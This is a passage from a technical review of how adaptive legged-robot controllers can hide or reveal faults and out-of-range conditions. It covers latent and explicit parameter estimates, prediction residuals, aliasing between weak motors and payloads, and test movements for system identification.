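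*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) applies a similar gate to a Go2's vision, ignoring the camera features when a learned reliability score drops too low.

### Disagreement about future reward

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) introduces UARL, which measures disagreement among critics instead of among estimates of hidden conditions. A critic is a network that predicts how much reward the robot will collect after taking an action in a given state. UARL trains several critics to make accurate predictions on data from the current training range, and adds a loss term meant to make them disagree on simulated data from a wider range. GRAM instead relies on extrapolation to make its estimates disagree more outside the training range.

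In one simulated test, Danesh and colleagues increased the body mass of a four-legged robot and gradually widened the training range to include the heavier versions. The spread consistently separated in-range from out-of-range masses, while the competing methods did so inconsistently or not at all. The researchers set the threshold from 100 in-range runs. They once describe it as the 5th percentile, which would flag about 95% of normal runs, but their plots label it as a 95% limit, which is presumably what they meant.

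They also used UARL to decide whether a policy was ready for a real ANYmal-D quadruped. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and computed the critics' disagreement offline. With a training range of −1 to 1 kg for added mass, the disagreement exceeded the threshold, so they did not approve the new policy. After they widened the range to −3 to 3 kg and trained further, the disagreement no longer exceeded the threshold. They made a similar adjustment for friction. The approved policy then carried a 3 kg payload and completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo without failure. These trials support the decision to approve the second policy, but they don't show that the first would have failed.

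Running the same check while the robot walks would be harder. Critics often take inputs that only a simulator can provide, such as the true inertial parameters and foot forces used by the critic of Ren and colleagues. An engineer would have to train extra critics that use only the robot's own sensors. If their inputs are limited to the current state and action, their outputs can reflect a heavy payload only once it changes the robot's posture or commands.

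## What the adaptation module absorbs without any warning

Every alarm built on an adaptation estimate goes off only when the estimate behaves unusually, such as by leaving its range, staying at the edge of that range, fluctuating rapidly or moving away from the training latents. A fault sets off none of these alarms if it makes the robot move just as it would under some ordinary condition.

### A weak motor that looks like a load

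Suppose the A1's legs push straight up with a commanded force $F$. The motors deliver a fraction $\kappa$ of that force, and the robot and its load have a total mass $m$. The upward acceleration is

$$a=\frac{\kappa F}{m}-g$$

Motor strength and mass appear only as the ratio $\kappa/m$, so their effects cannot be told apart from vertical motion. An unloaded 12 kg robot with motors at 80% strength has a ratio of 0.8/12, or 1/15. A robot with full-strength motors and a 3 kg load weighs 15 kg and also has a ratio of 1/15, so the two accelerate identically under every command.

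Kumar and colleagues trained on motor strengths of 90% to 110% and payloads of 0 to 6 kg, so the fault is out of range, but a 3 kg load is in the middle of the payload range. Other in-range combinations fit the motion equally well, from 90% motors with 1.5 kg to 110% motors with 4.5 kg. If training draws both values uniformly and all the motors share one strength, the ideal estimate averages these combinations to about 3 kg and full-strength motors. Both values are wrong, but neither is near the limits of its training range.

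The lowest ratio of motor strength to total mass in training is 0.9/18, or 0.05, for motors at 90% strength and a 6 kg load. An unloaded robot reaches this ratio when its motors fall to 60%, so any uniform weakness between 90% and 60% matches some combination of strength and load in the training range. Moderate overloads can go unnoticed in the same way. A healthy robot carrying 7 kg moves vertically like one with motors at 92% and a load of about 5.5 kg. A healthy robot's vertical motion stops matching anything in the training range only when the load exceeds 8 kg.

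Walking gives the module more evidence than vertical motion for telling a weak motor from a load on the trunk. A weak motor swings a leg through the air more slowly, while a trunk load doesn't change the leg's mass. If the module picks up this difference, the closest in-range match is a 90% motor with a 1.5 kg load. An explicit strength estimate would then stay at the lower edge of its range, where a pile-up test could detect it. However, Kumar and colleagues also varied joint stiffness from 50 to 60 in training. An 80% motor at the robot's normal stiffness of 55 responds to an angle error like a full-strength motor with a stiffness of 44. A 90% motor at the lowest trained stiffness responds almost the same way, like a full-strength motor with a stiffness of 45.

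Some combinations of parameters cannot be separated by any movement. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) explains that a body's mass properties add no information if they don't affect the torque at the joint before it and act on the neighboring body in the same way at every joint angle. For example, a small weight exactly on the knee's axis could belong to either the thigh or the shin. This aliasing is harmless because the robot moves identically in either case. The confusion between strength and mass is more serious because it depends on how the robot is moving.

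An explicit module can also lack training examples of the fault. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* trains its Go2 policy on motor strengths from 50% to 150%, but the module's training data cover only changes in joint limits and trunk mass. In vertical motion, a 15.7 kg robot with 80% motors behaves like a healthy one carrying 3.9 kg, well below the 7 kg limit. The module also outputs a torque limit for each joint. If this limit never varied in the training data, the lowest-error output is always the normal value. An engineer could then see an ordinary load and apparently healthy motors, although nobody has tested this case.

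### Effects without a parameter

When the simulator has no parameter for an effect, an ideal module's estimate moves to the in-range conditions that imitate it best. Suppose training draws conditions uniformly, and the random error in each next state is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every channel. The weight of a condition $e$ in the ideal estimate is then

$$w(e)\propto\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k\left\|s_{k+1}-f(s_k,a_k;e)\right\|^2\right]$$

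where the sum runs over the recent history. Only the differences between conditions matter. If the best-fitting condition has a sum of $50\sigma^2$ and another has $70\sigma^2$, the first gets about 22,000 times as much weight. With sums of $1{,}000\sigma^2$ and $1{,}020\sigma^2$ the ratio is the same, although neither condition fits well. The estimate can therefore be steady when every available explanation is poor, and a module that outputs only the estimate gives no sign of how poor the fit is. A real network may behave differently, since its training data contain no such motion.

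A short sensor delay is a good example. If the joint controller receives each angle $d$ seconds late, it uses roughly $q-d\,\dot q$ instead of $q$. Putting this into the spring-like rule gives

$$\tau\approx K_p(\hat q-q)-(K_d-K_p\,d)\,\dot q$$

so for slow movements the delay acts like a loss of damping. With the A1's gains of 55 and 0.8, a delay of 5 milliseconds lowers the effective damping to 0.525, which is inside the training range of 0.4 to 0.8. Damping is not among the 17 conditions that the module's latent encodes, so the estimate may hardly change. A 20-millisecond delay would make the damping negative, which training never covered.

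Ground that sinks by a few centimeters can resemble uneven terrain, because the leg has to extend further before it bears weight, as it does when the foot lands in a shallow hole. Kumar and colleagues trained on bumpy ground and deliberately made the terrain input coarse, rounding the height under each foot to the first decimal place and passing on only the highest of the four. A module trained on that input is unlikely to respond to a foot that sinks 3 centimeters.

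Drag on a leg is harder to imitate because no single value of motor strength matches it at every level of effort. Suppose a trailing cable resists a joint with a constant 1 newton-metre. When the motor pushes with 10 newton-metres, the leg moves as if the motor were at 90% strength. At 20 newton-metres, the equivalent strength is 95%. The module updates its estimate about ten times a second, so it can settle near 90% during gentle walking and near 95% on a climb, but its half-second window is probably too long to follow changes within a single step.

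Yu and colleagues, who developed UP-OSI, argue that letting the estimates change over time makes the model more expressive, which helps it match real dynamics that fixed parameters cannot represent. This flexibility is a drawback for an alarm, because an out-of-range effect can go unnoticed if each stretch of motion resembles some in-range condition, even if no single condition fits the whole run. A test for flicker in the estimates could catch the changes, but only if they are larger than the estimates' normal variation.

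### Ordinary settings that make up for missing physics

*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) tested how well a policy's parameter inputs can compensate for physics that its simulator lacked. The policy takes physical parameters as an input, as in UP-OSI. In the new environment, the method searched for the input values that earned the most reward, usually with a budget of 30,000 control steps, instead of trying to identify the true parameters.

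All the tests were in simulation. A one-legged hopper trained with a rigid foot moved forward on a soft foot without falling, while the three comparison methods failed. A four-legged robot trained with a linear motor model still walked with a more realistic nonlinear one, but a policy trained with ordinary randomization tended to sink to the ground. Other robots coped with added delays of 8 and 50 milliseconds and with a different physics engine.

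When the hopper moved to the other physics engine, the search failed if training had varied only foot mass and the bounciness of contact, but succeeded if training had also varied friction, torso mass and joint strength. Yu, Liu and Turk suggest that varying only two parameters produced too few different behaviors. Randomizing more parameters probably also gives an adaptation module more ways to match an unmodeled effect, so the same change that makes the policy more capable may make the alarm less sensitive.

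*Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization* (2019) reports that a similar search, over two or three latent numbers, transferred walking policies from simulation to a real two-legged robot. In both methods, the search selects the inputs that work best. A soft-footed hopper might walk best with an input that normally means low friction or a heavy torso, and a monitor reading that input would detect nothing unusual.

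An adaptation module doesn't search for reward, however, and it may settle on worse values. UP-OSI did about as well as the search on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but failed on the soft foot. Yu, Liu and Turk explain that an estimator matches new motion to similar motion from training, which can fail when the new dynamics differ too much. The robot could then walk badly while its estimates look ordinary. The paper reports only rewards, so we can't tell whether UP-OSI's estimates looked ordinary in these tests.

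### Walking beyond the training conditions

The A1 trials of Kumar and colleagues are the best-known evidence that an adaptive controller can handle conditions it never trained on. Besides carrying 12 kg loads and walking on sand and mud, the robot crossed uneven foam and a memory-foam mattress in every trial. It stepped down 15 centimeters in 80% of trials and crossed oiled plastic in 90%. Outdoors, it descended stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training included no stairs, and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%.

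Each indoor success rate comes from only five trials, so even with five successes the true rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. More importantly for an alarm, these trials measured whether the robot succeeded, how long it stayed up and how far it walked. Kumar and colleagues published traces of the estimated latent vector for the oil and for a 5 kg load, but not for the foam, the mattress, the stairs or the 12 kg load, so we can't tell whether it moved far from its training values in those trials.

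They also ran an ablation, in which they removed the adaptation module to see how much it contributed. In simulation, they drew the conditions from ranges somewhat wider than in training, so at least one parameter was probably out of range most of the time. The success rates cover 1,000 episodes for each of three trained policies:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true latent vector | 76.2% |
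| Policy with the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by randomization alone, without a latent vector | 62.4% |
| Policy with explicit estimates of the physical conditions | 56.5% |
| The adaptive policy with its module switched off | 52.1% |

Switching off the module lowered performance by 21 percentage points, so the policy clearly uses the latent vector. However, this drop probably overstates how useful the information is, because the policy learned to rely on an input that it no longer receives in a meaningful form. The policy trained without a latent vector is a fairer comparison, and the policy with the adaptation module outperforms it by 11 points.

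On hardware, the policy without its adaptation module still walked on a wooden floor with no tuning, so the latent vector may matter little in easy conditions.

### Whether latents carry physical information

Zhong (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Quadrupedal Robots*, a student report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that policies trained by Kumar and colleagues' method are robust but hardly adaptive. If so, an alarm on the latent vector would be monitoring a signal that the policy mostly ignores. Zhong trained such policies and added random noise to the latent vector $z$, whose 12 components lie between −1 and 1:

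$$z\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\left(z+U(-\sigma,\sigma),\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $U(-\sigma,\sigma)$ is a uniform random number and "clip" cuts off values outside the limits. Raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 2 hardly changed how well the simulated robot followed speed commands, even when the latent vector came from the true conditions.

The noise did not remove all the information, however. At $\sigma=2$, which Zhong describes as pure noise, the clipped value still averages exactly $z/2$, so a component of 0.8 would average 0.4. If the noise changes at every step, the robot's inertia may smooth out much of it, leaving a weaker version of the original signal. Shuffling latent vectors between robots with different loads would be a stronger test.

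Zhong's other results also suggest that the latent vector matters. The report compares a "teacher," which gets its latent vector from the true conditions, with a "student," which estimates the vector from recent motion. At a commanded 1 metre per second over mixed terrain, the speed error was 0.12 metres per second for the teacher and 0.36 for the student. Both use the same policy network and differ only in how they obtain the vector, so a policy that ignored it would have performed equally well in both cases. The policy may tolerate rapid random noise much better than an estimate that is consistently wrong.

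The conditions were also relatively mild. Zhong lists payloads of 0 to 2.5 kg and friction coefficients of 0.5 to 1.25, much narrower ranges than those of Kumar and colleagues. One gait may work well enough across these ranges, and if so, reinforcement learning would do little to make the policy depend on the latent vector. This would also be consistent with the A1's success on a wooden floor without its module.

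Zhong then replaced the encoder with a frozen network trained to predict the robot's next joint positions and velocities. The new policy followed speed commands better, and noise in the latent vector now worsened its performance. This agrees with Beddow and colleagues' crane results, where latents trained to predict motion worked much better as an alarm than latents trained to help a policy.

*TAR* (Mousa, Karavis and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a latent can encode mass. It trains a simulated quadruped's encoder to produce latents close to those of a network given the true conditions, and far from latents recorded under other conditions. Different masses form a clear gradient when the latents are plotted with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat map while trying to keep neighbors together. When friction varies too, points with the same mass but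 different friction largely overlap.

The gradient comes partly from the training method, which rewards the encoder for separating different conditions, so Kumar and colleagues' latents may not contain one. Mousa and colleagues attribute the overlap to mass dominating the latent space. Another possible reason is that the feet rarely slipped, so the recorded motion contained little information about friction. In either case, an alarm on this latent would probably be better at detecting a change in load than a change in the floor. Mousa and colleagues also tested a 15 kg payload, 5 kg above the training maximum, but measured only speed errors and falls.

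*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines how a latent changes while Cassie, a 31 kg two-legged robot, moves. An encoder compresses two seconds of the robot's motion into the latent. It learns together with the policy and doesn't copy another network's latents. In a simulation of running, two components of the latent closely followed the impact forces on the left and right feet.

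Li and colleagues then changed one property at a time. They shifted the links' centers of mass, added 30% to the links' masses, raised the joint gains by 40%, increased joint damping, made the floor slippery and added a 25-millisecond delay. Each change visibly altered the latent during running, and the robot followed its speed command almost as well as before. Training had varied the joint gains by only 30%, so the latent responded to at least one out-of-range parameter. But Li and colleagues did not compare this response with the latent's response to in-range gains, so the result does not show that a threshold could separate the two.

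The latent also shows aliasing. When a steady 40-newton force pushed the robot backward for three seconds, the two components that tracked foot impacts shifted lower, although the impacts were no weaker, then returned to their previous pattern after the push ended. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder combines pushes and ground forces because both enter the robot's equations as external forces. Sensor noise at twice the training limit barely changed the latent. Filtering out noise improves control, but an alarm based on this latent would probably miss a sensor that had become twice as noisy.

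These results make it unlikely that latents generally lack physical information. How much they contain depends on the training objective, the range of conditions and the robot's movement. The policy that Li and colleagues trained with their own version of Kumar and colleagues' method failed to learn to run, so their findings about the latent may not apply to modules trained with the original method.

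### Successful adaptation and hidden loss

An adaptation module is meant to absorb changes. If a robot crosses a mattress safely because the module's estimate settles on a condition that produces the right gait, an alarm would only interrupt the crossing. Similarly, estimating a 3 kg load when the motors are actually weak may be good enough for control, because the policy pushes harder, as it would under a real load, and the robot keeps walking.

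The mistake matters more when someone uses the estimate to decide what the robot can do next. A healthy A1 reaches the lowest trained ratio of strength to mass at a load of 8 kg, but with motors at 80% strength it reaches that ratio at 4 kg. If an operator adds a 5 kg load, which is within the training range, the weak robot accelerates like a healthy one carrying 9.25 kg. Before then, all the estimates could have been normal, although the robot had already lost half of its capacity for extra weight. If the motors are failing because they are overheating, the extra effort may also speed up the failure.

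An explicit estimate can still reveal such a fault if the operator knows the true load. An estimate of 3 kg on an empty robot is wrong, even though it is well within the training range. Routine checks with no load and with one known weight would catch some faults that no range check can. Engineers can check a latent estimate in a similar way if they save its values from the same test on a healthy robot.

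Compensation can also be visible in the robot's path. Li and colleagues shifted the center of mass of every link in the simulated Cassie 8 centimeters backward, beyond the training range, and commanded it to walk forward. A policy trained only to walk forward fell, but one trained on many walking commands stayed upright by using what it had learned about walking backward. Under a steady sideways pull of 22 newtons, the same policy kept its balance by stepping sideways and drifted well off course, which an operator watching the path could notice regardless of how the latent changed.

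The responses below are for a robot with no other faults, unless the table says otherwise. The calculated responses assume an ideal module and have not been confirmed on a robot.

| Effect | Response of the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All motors at 80%, no load | Can settle near a 3 kg load and full-strength motors | Calculation for vertical motion |
| 7 kg load, with a 6 kg training limit | Can settle near 5.5 kg and 92% motors | Calculation for vertical motion |
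| Sensor delay of 5 milliseconds | May hardly change, because the delay resembles lower damping | Calculation for slow joint movements |
| Ground that sinks a few centimeters | May hardly change, because it resembles uneven terrain | Inference from the coarse terrain input |
| Constant drag on one joint | Resembles a weak motor whose strength varies with effort | Calculation |
| Foam, mattress, stairs or a 12 kg load | Unknown, although the robot usually succeeded | Hardware trials of Kumar and colleagues |
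| Friction and mass varying together | Separates masses but largely overlaps for friction | Simulation by Mousa and colleagues |
| Joint gains 40% too high | Changes visibly, but with no known alarm threshold | Simulation by Li and colleagues |
| Steady push | Changes the components that also track foot impacts | Simulation by Li and colleagues |
| Sensor noise at twice the training limit | Hardly changes | Simulation by Li and colleagues |

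## Reading the two signals together

An engineer can check a prediction residual and an adaptation estimate against each other by feeding the estimate back into a dynamics model. If the estimate is right, the model should now predict the robot's motion. This takes two predictions at every step:

$$r^{0}_t=s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t;p_0),\qquad r^{A}_t=s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t;\hat p_t)$$

The fixed-reference residual $r^0$ always uses the nominal parameters $p_0$, such as no payload and full-strength motors. The adapted residual $r^A$ uses the module's current estimate $\hat p_t$. A large fixed-reference residual means something differs from nominal, and the adapted residual shows whether the current estimate accounts for it.

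The estimate has to come from motion before the step it helps to predict. Otherwise, the model's input already contains information about the outcome. A module that updates ten times a second makes this easy, because each estimate can be tested on the ten steps that follow it.

The residuals also need separate thresholds. The threshold for the fixed-reference residual comes from normal runs at nominal settings, so the residual will exceed it every time the robot picks up an ordinary parcel. This makes the residual more useful in a log than as an alarm. For the adapted residual, the engineer sets the threshold by simulating the whole training range with the module running, because ordinary estimation errors also cause prediction errors. For example, if a 12 kg robot carrying 5 kg pushes off with 240 newtons, a 0.7 kg error in the mass estimate shifts the predicted acceleration by about 0.6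 m/s².

According to Han and Narendra's *Second Level Adaptation Using Multiple Models*, control engineers have combined fixed and adaptive models since the 1990s, though mainly to improve control while a system adapts. In 2011, Hsiao and Weng used two predictors to detect motor faults in *A Dual-Model Fault Detection Approach with Application to Actuators of Robot Manipulators*. One predicted motion from the motor commands, and the other assumed only that velocity is the rate of change of position. They tuned the command-based model to be the more accurate one on a healthy robot, so a motor fault made the other model more accurate. They report that this worked well on a real two-joint arm. Neither model took an adaptation estimate as input.

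### A predictor for latent estimates

A simulator accepts a payload in kilograms but has no setting for a latent vector. The engineer therefore has to train a predictor that takes the latent as a third input, by minimizing

$$\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t,\hat z_t)\right\|^2$$

on simulated motion from the whole training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses this loss to train a predictor and a history encoder together. If a policy already depends on the latent, the engineer should freeze the adaptation module and train only the predictor. The average latent from unloaded runs can serve as the fixed reference. The predictor should have no history window of its own, since it could then absorb a change without using the latent.

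Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, tested a predictor of this kind on a simulated Franka Panda arm holding a cube. An encoder turns the last 240 milliseconds of motion and joint torque into four numbers, which adjust the inertia and gravity terms of a learned model. They trained it on cubes of 0.1 to 2 kg and tested it on cubes of up to 4 kg. The table gives the average error in the cube's predicted position after 300 milliseconds:

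| Predictor | 0.1–2 kg | 2–4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' model | 4.9 cm | 6.8 cm |
| CaDM, an earlier network that also infers a latent | 6.1 cm | 11.4 cm |
| DeLaN, a physics-based network without a latent | 7.0 cm | 25.8 cm |

They also swapped the latent during a 3 kg carry. With the latent inferred from that carry, the prediction stayed close to the real path. With the average latent from 0.1 kg carries, the predicted arm drifted upward, and the error rose to 25.8 cm. The swap in effect compares the residual from an adapted latent with the residual from a fixed reference latent.

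The experiment also shows a weakness of the adapted residual as a range alarm. The model's error rose by only 37% outside the training range, so a threshold loose enough for normal operation could miss many out-of-range loads. A check on the latent itself might catch them, because the latents of heavier cubes continued in the same direction beyond the training latents. However, Lee and colleagues had used mass labels to organize the latents. A latent trained only to help a policy may leave out information the predictor needs, which would make the adapted residual fairly large even inside the range.

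### Four combinations

An estimate is well inside its range if its distance from the nearest edge is greater than its usual error. For payload, only the upper edge matters, since an empty robot is normally at the lower edge. For a latent, the engineer can use its distance from the training latents instead.

| | Adapted residual small | Adapted residual large |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate well inside its range | Nominal conditions, an in-range change or an alias | An effect the estimate cannot represent, a sensor fault, an unfamiliar state or a very recent change |
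| Estimate near or beyond the edge | A condition near or beyond the edge that the estimate describes fairly well | An out-of-range condition that the estimate describes badly |

If the estimate looks ordinary but the adapted residual is large, the estimate does not explain the robot's motion well. The cause could be a loose cable or a load that landed a tenth of a second ago. If the residual stays large after the history window has filled with new motion, the recent change is ruled out. Disagreement among several predictors would point to an unfamiliar state, and a wide spread among the module's own estimates, as in GRAM, is another reason to distrust them.

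When the estimate is at the edge of the training range and the adapted residual is small, the robot is moving like one at the limit of its training, and the operator should treat it that way even if the true load is slightly inside the limit. When the adapted residual is also large, the estimate may still indicate the direction of the problem, but its value is unreliable, and a payload estimate of 5.9 kg could mean 7 kg or 12 kg.

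An ordinary estimate with a small adapted residual is the hard combination to interpret. If the fixed-reference residual is also small, either conditions are nominal or the robot hasn't moved in a way that would reveal a difference. If the fixed-reference residual is large, the cause may be an ordinary load or an out-of-range effect that the module represents as an ordinary load. For example, all motors at 80% strength can look like a 3 kg payload. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* notes that extra payload and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration.

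Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, show that a small residual can be misleading. They fitted two unknown parameters of a simulated mass-and-damper system to each of two recordings, one of a sustained push and one of a push that alternated between strong and weak. Both fitted models reproduced their recordings with errors close to the noise level. But the parameters from the sustained push were far from the true ones and predicted a new movement poorly, while those from the alternating push were accurate. A small adapted residual is therefore better evidence if it stays small while the robot stands, turns, stops and climbs.

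### Four cases with illustrative numbers

The numbers in these cases are illustrative and assume a 12 kg robot, the training ranges of Kumar and colleagues, and an ideal module that returns the best-fitting average. Ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² for body acceleration and 0.5 newton-metres for joint torque. Both residuals have a threshold of 1.5 in the same units.

When the robot pushes off with 240 newtons under the 9 kg load, the fixed-reference model is again wrong by 8.6 m/s². The ideal estimate of 5.9 kg reduces the error to 2.0 m/s², which is still above the threshold. Even so, the estimate removes 95% of the squared error, so the share it explains would be a poor alarm.

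A real module may give a different result, but at least one check fails in each of these three cases. If its estimate reaches 9 kg, the adapted residual disappears but the range check fails. If the estimate drifts back to 3 kg, it looks ordinary but leaves an error of 4.6 m/s². A module that also estimates motor strength could settle on 6 kg and 90% motors, which leaves an error of only 0.6 m/s² but puts both estimates at the edges of their ranges.

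The robot can stand still on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.03 without trouble, but the module then has no evidence about friction, so its estimate is the training average of about 2.3. When the robot takes an ordinary step, each of the two feet on the ground needs 15 newtons of sideways friction while carrying 60 newtons, but the ice can provide only 1.8. The body accelerates at 0.3 m/s² when both models predicted 2.5, so both residuals jump to 2.2 at once. As the history window fills with data from the slip, the friction estimate falls to about 0.05 and the adapted residual shrinks to about 0.2.

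If the robot then stands still for longer than the half-second window, the window no longer contains the slip. The estimate returns to 2.3, and everything looks normal even though the robot is still on the ice. The alarm should therefore stay on until the robot has left the ice. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes freezing adaptation when the signals are unlikely to improve the estimate. A monitor could similarly keep the last friction estimate that was based on a slip, while the policy keeps using the current one.

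How added control delay affects the two signals depends on what the module estimates. If joint angles reach the controller 5 milliseconds late, a knee moving at 4 radians per second receives 1.1 newton-metres more torque than the fixed-reference model predicts. This error is below the threshold, and a module that estimates damping would fit it with an ordinary value of 0.53. With a 20-millisecond delay, the fixed-reference error is 4.4 newton-metres. The damping estimate stops at its lower limit of 0.4, leaving an error of 2.8 newton-metres. A module that doesn't estimate damping has no suitable parameter to adjust, so its estimates can look ordinary while most of the 4.4 newton-metre error remains.

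For the weak motor, suppose a fault in one knee cuts that leg's push to 60% of the commanded force, and the module estimates only payload. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs take turns carrying the body. When the pair containing the weak leg pushes with a commanded 120 newtons, the body receives 96, an error of 2.0 m/s² for the fixed-reference model. The other pair pushes normally. The module's window covers both pairs, so its estimate falls between the values that would fit each one, at a load of about 1.3 kg. That leaves errors of −1.0 m/s² on one pair and +1.0 on the other, both below the threshold. These signed errors cancel when averaged over the whole gait, but averaging them separately for each pair would expose the fault.

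| Case | Fixed-reference residual | Estimate | Adapted residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 8.6 m/s² | 5.9 kg, at the edge | 2.0 m/s², large |
| Ice, before the first slip | 0 | Friction 2.3, inside | 0, small |
| Ice, at the first slip | 2.2 m/s² | Friction 2.3, inside | 2.2 m/s², large |
| Ice, during continued slipping | About 2.2 m/s² | Friction 0.05, at the edge | 0.2 m/s², small |
| 5 ms delay, damping estimated | 1.1 N·m | Damping 0.53, inside | Near 0, small |
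| 20 ms delay, damping estimated | 4.4 N·m | Damping 0.4, at the edge | 2.8 N·m, large |
| One weak leg, only payload estimated | 2.0 m/s² on one pair | 1.3 kg, inside | ±1.0 m/s², small |

### Measurements that break an alias

A weak motor and a load affect motor current differently, so measuring the current can help tell them apart. If the controller commands 15 newton-metres and the current corresponds to only 12, the motor is producing less torque than commanded. If the current matches the command and the knee still sags, a load is more likely. But a motor whose magnets have weakened produces less torque from the same current, so this check would miss it. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) notes that current gives a good enough torque estimate for motors with low gear ratios, while friction, backlash and hysteresis distort the estimate at higher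 ratios.

Force sensors in the feet can test payload more directly. Over several strides of steady walking, the total vertical force on the feet averages the weight of the robot and its load. An extra 9 kg adds 88 newtons, however strong the motors are. But the sensors must measure this force directly. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) instead calculates foot force from joint torques and leg geometry, so an error in the torque readings carries over into the force estimate.

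Some force estimators also include a learned correction, such as the one in *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026), which compensates for errors due to inertia, friction and mismatched actuators. The correction is useful for control, but it could also remove evidence of a failing actuator, so a monitor should log the uncorrected force estimate as well.

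Comparing legs helps when only one is faulty. *An Identification Scheme for Robot Actuator Faults* (De Luca and Mattone, 2005) uses a separate residual for each motor to reconstruct how that motor's fault develops over time. On a walking robot, a load over one corner can look like a weak leg while that leg is on the ground, but it doesn't slow the leg's swing. Comparing legs can't detect a weakness that all the motors share, such as one caused by low battery voltage.

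Torque use, the highest torque in a stride divided by the motor's limit, shows how much reserve is left but doesn't identify a cause. It can overstate the reserve if the motor no longer reaches its nominal limit. For example, a peak of 18 newton-metres is 60% of a nominal 30 newton-metre limit, but 75% of the real limit if the motor can now reach only 24.

### Estimating force from joint motion

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, trained an explicit estimator for the Unitree Go1 quadruped that outputs the external force on the body along three axes, in newtons. It uses the last 0.18 seconds of joint motion, body rotation, tilt, actions and commands, but not motor current or foot force. The simulated training forces ranged from 0 to 70 newtons in every direction. They trained the estimator together with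 the policy, which uses the estimated force to adjust its gait.

In simulation, with forces of up to 50 newtons, the force estimate had an average error of 1.4 to 2.8 newtons per axis. Wang and colleagues then tested the estimate on a standing robot. Under the load of a 5 kg dumbbell (49 newtons), the estimate settled at 45.9 newtons. For horizontal pulls of 41 and 45 newtons, measured with a spring scale, the estimates were 39.7 and 50.1 newtons. The response to the dumbbell took about a second, several times longer than the history window, so an operator should wait at least that long before interpreting a new estimate.

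The three axes let the estimator distinguish a weight from a sideways pull, but not a payload from a person pressing down with the same force. An operator can check its output with a known weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that contact, terrain and actuation can confound the estimate. They list no variation in motor strength among their training conditions, so a weak motor could well appear as a downward force.

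In another trial, the robot carried 8.5 kg, about 83 newtons, which is beyond the training limit. The robot stood higher and pitched less than one running an ordinary randomized policy. The force estimate was not compared with the true weight in this trial, so it is unclear whether a range check at 70 newtons would have triggered an alarm.

### Test movements

A short deliberate movement can provide evidence that ordinary walking doesn't. Engineers plan such movements with the Fisher information matrix, which adds up how strongly each parameter affects the predicted motion:

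$$F_{ij}=\sum_t\frac{b_{i,t}\cdot b_{j,t}}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $b_{i,t}$ is the change in the predicted next state at step $t$ per unit change in parameter $i$, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. For motor strength $\kappa$ and mass $m$, the information about strength that remains when mass is also unknown is the Schur complement

$$S_\kappa=F_{\kappa\kappa}-\frac{F_{\kappa m}^2}{F_{mm}}$$

Suppose the robot only pushes straight up and down. A 1% increase in strength then has the same effect as a 1% decrease in mass. If we measure both in percentage changes, $F_{\kappa\kappa}=F_{mm}=I$ and $F_{\kappa m}=-I$, so $S_\kappa=I-I^2/I=0$. Pushing harder increases $I$ but leaves $S_\kappa$ at zero. Now suppose the robot also swings a leg in the air, where strength matters and trunk load doesn't. The swing adds $J$ to $F_{\kappa\kappa}$ alone, so $S_\kappa=J$, and all the evidence that separates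 the two causes comes from the swing.

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) used Fisher information to choose test commands for a real Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg. The team first fitted a simulator to recordings of ordinary motions. An optimizer then chose speeds, body tilts and gaits that minimized the trace of $F^{-1}$, a measure of total uncertainty. The chosen commands cover about 40 seconds of motion in 4-second segments, and the gaits include bounding and pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. On separate recordings, the refitted simulator's position error was 33% lower than that of the standard model with the payload added. Without the chosen commands, the reduction was 13%.

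The identified mass still rose by only 2.44 kg, about half the true payload, while the body's resistance to rolling was estimated at almost 16 times its unloaded value. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect overfitting or coupled parameters, because the robot moved too little in pitch and roll. Their fitting procedure also penalized departures from the default values, which may have kept the mass estimate low. The better predictions probably come partly from a more realistic motor model, in which torque fell 20% to 26% short near its limit. Better predictions combined with a wrong mass are troublesome on real hardware because, with a 3 kg training limit, the estimate would have passed a range check that the true payload should fail.

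Shin and colleagues designed their test movements to separate parameters more directly. Their method scores each parameter using its Schur complement and divides out much of the effect of how vigorously the robot moves. Each parameter keeps its best score from five 2-second segments, so one segment can be good for identifying friction and another for mass. On a simulated Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, the average error was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for the method of Sobanbabu and colleagues and 11.2% for ordinary commands.

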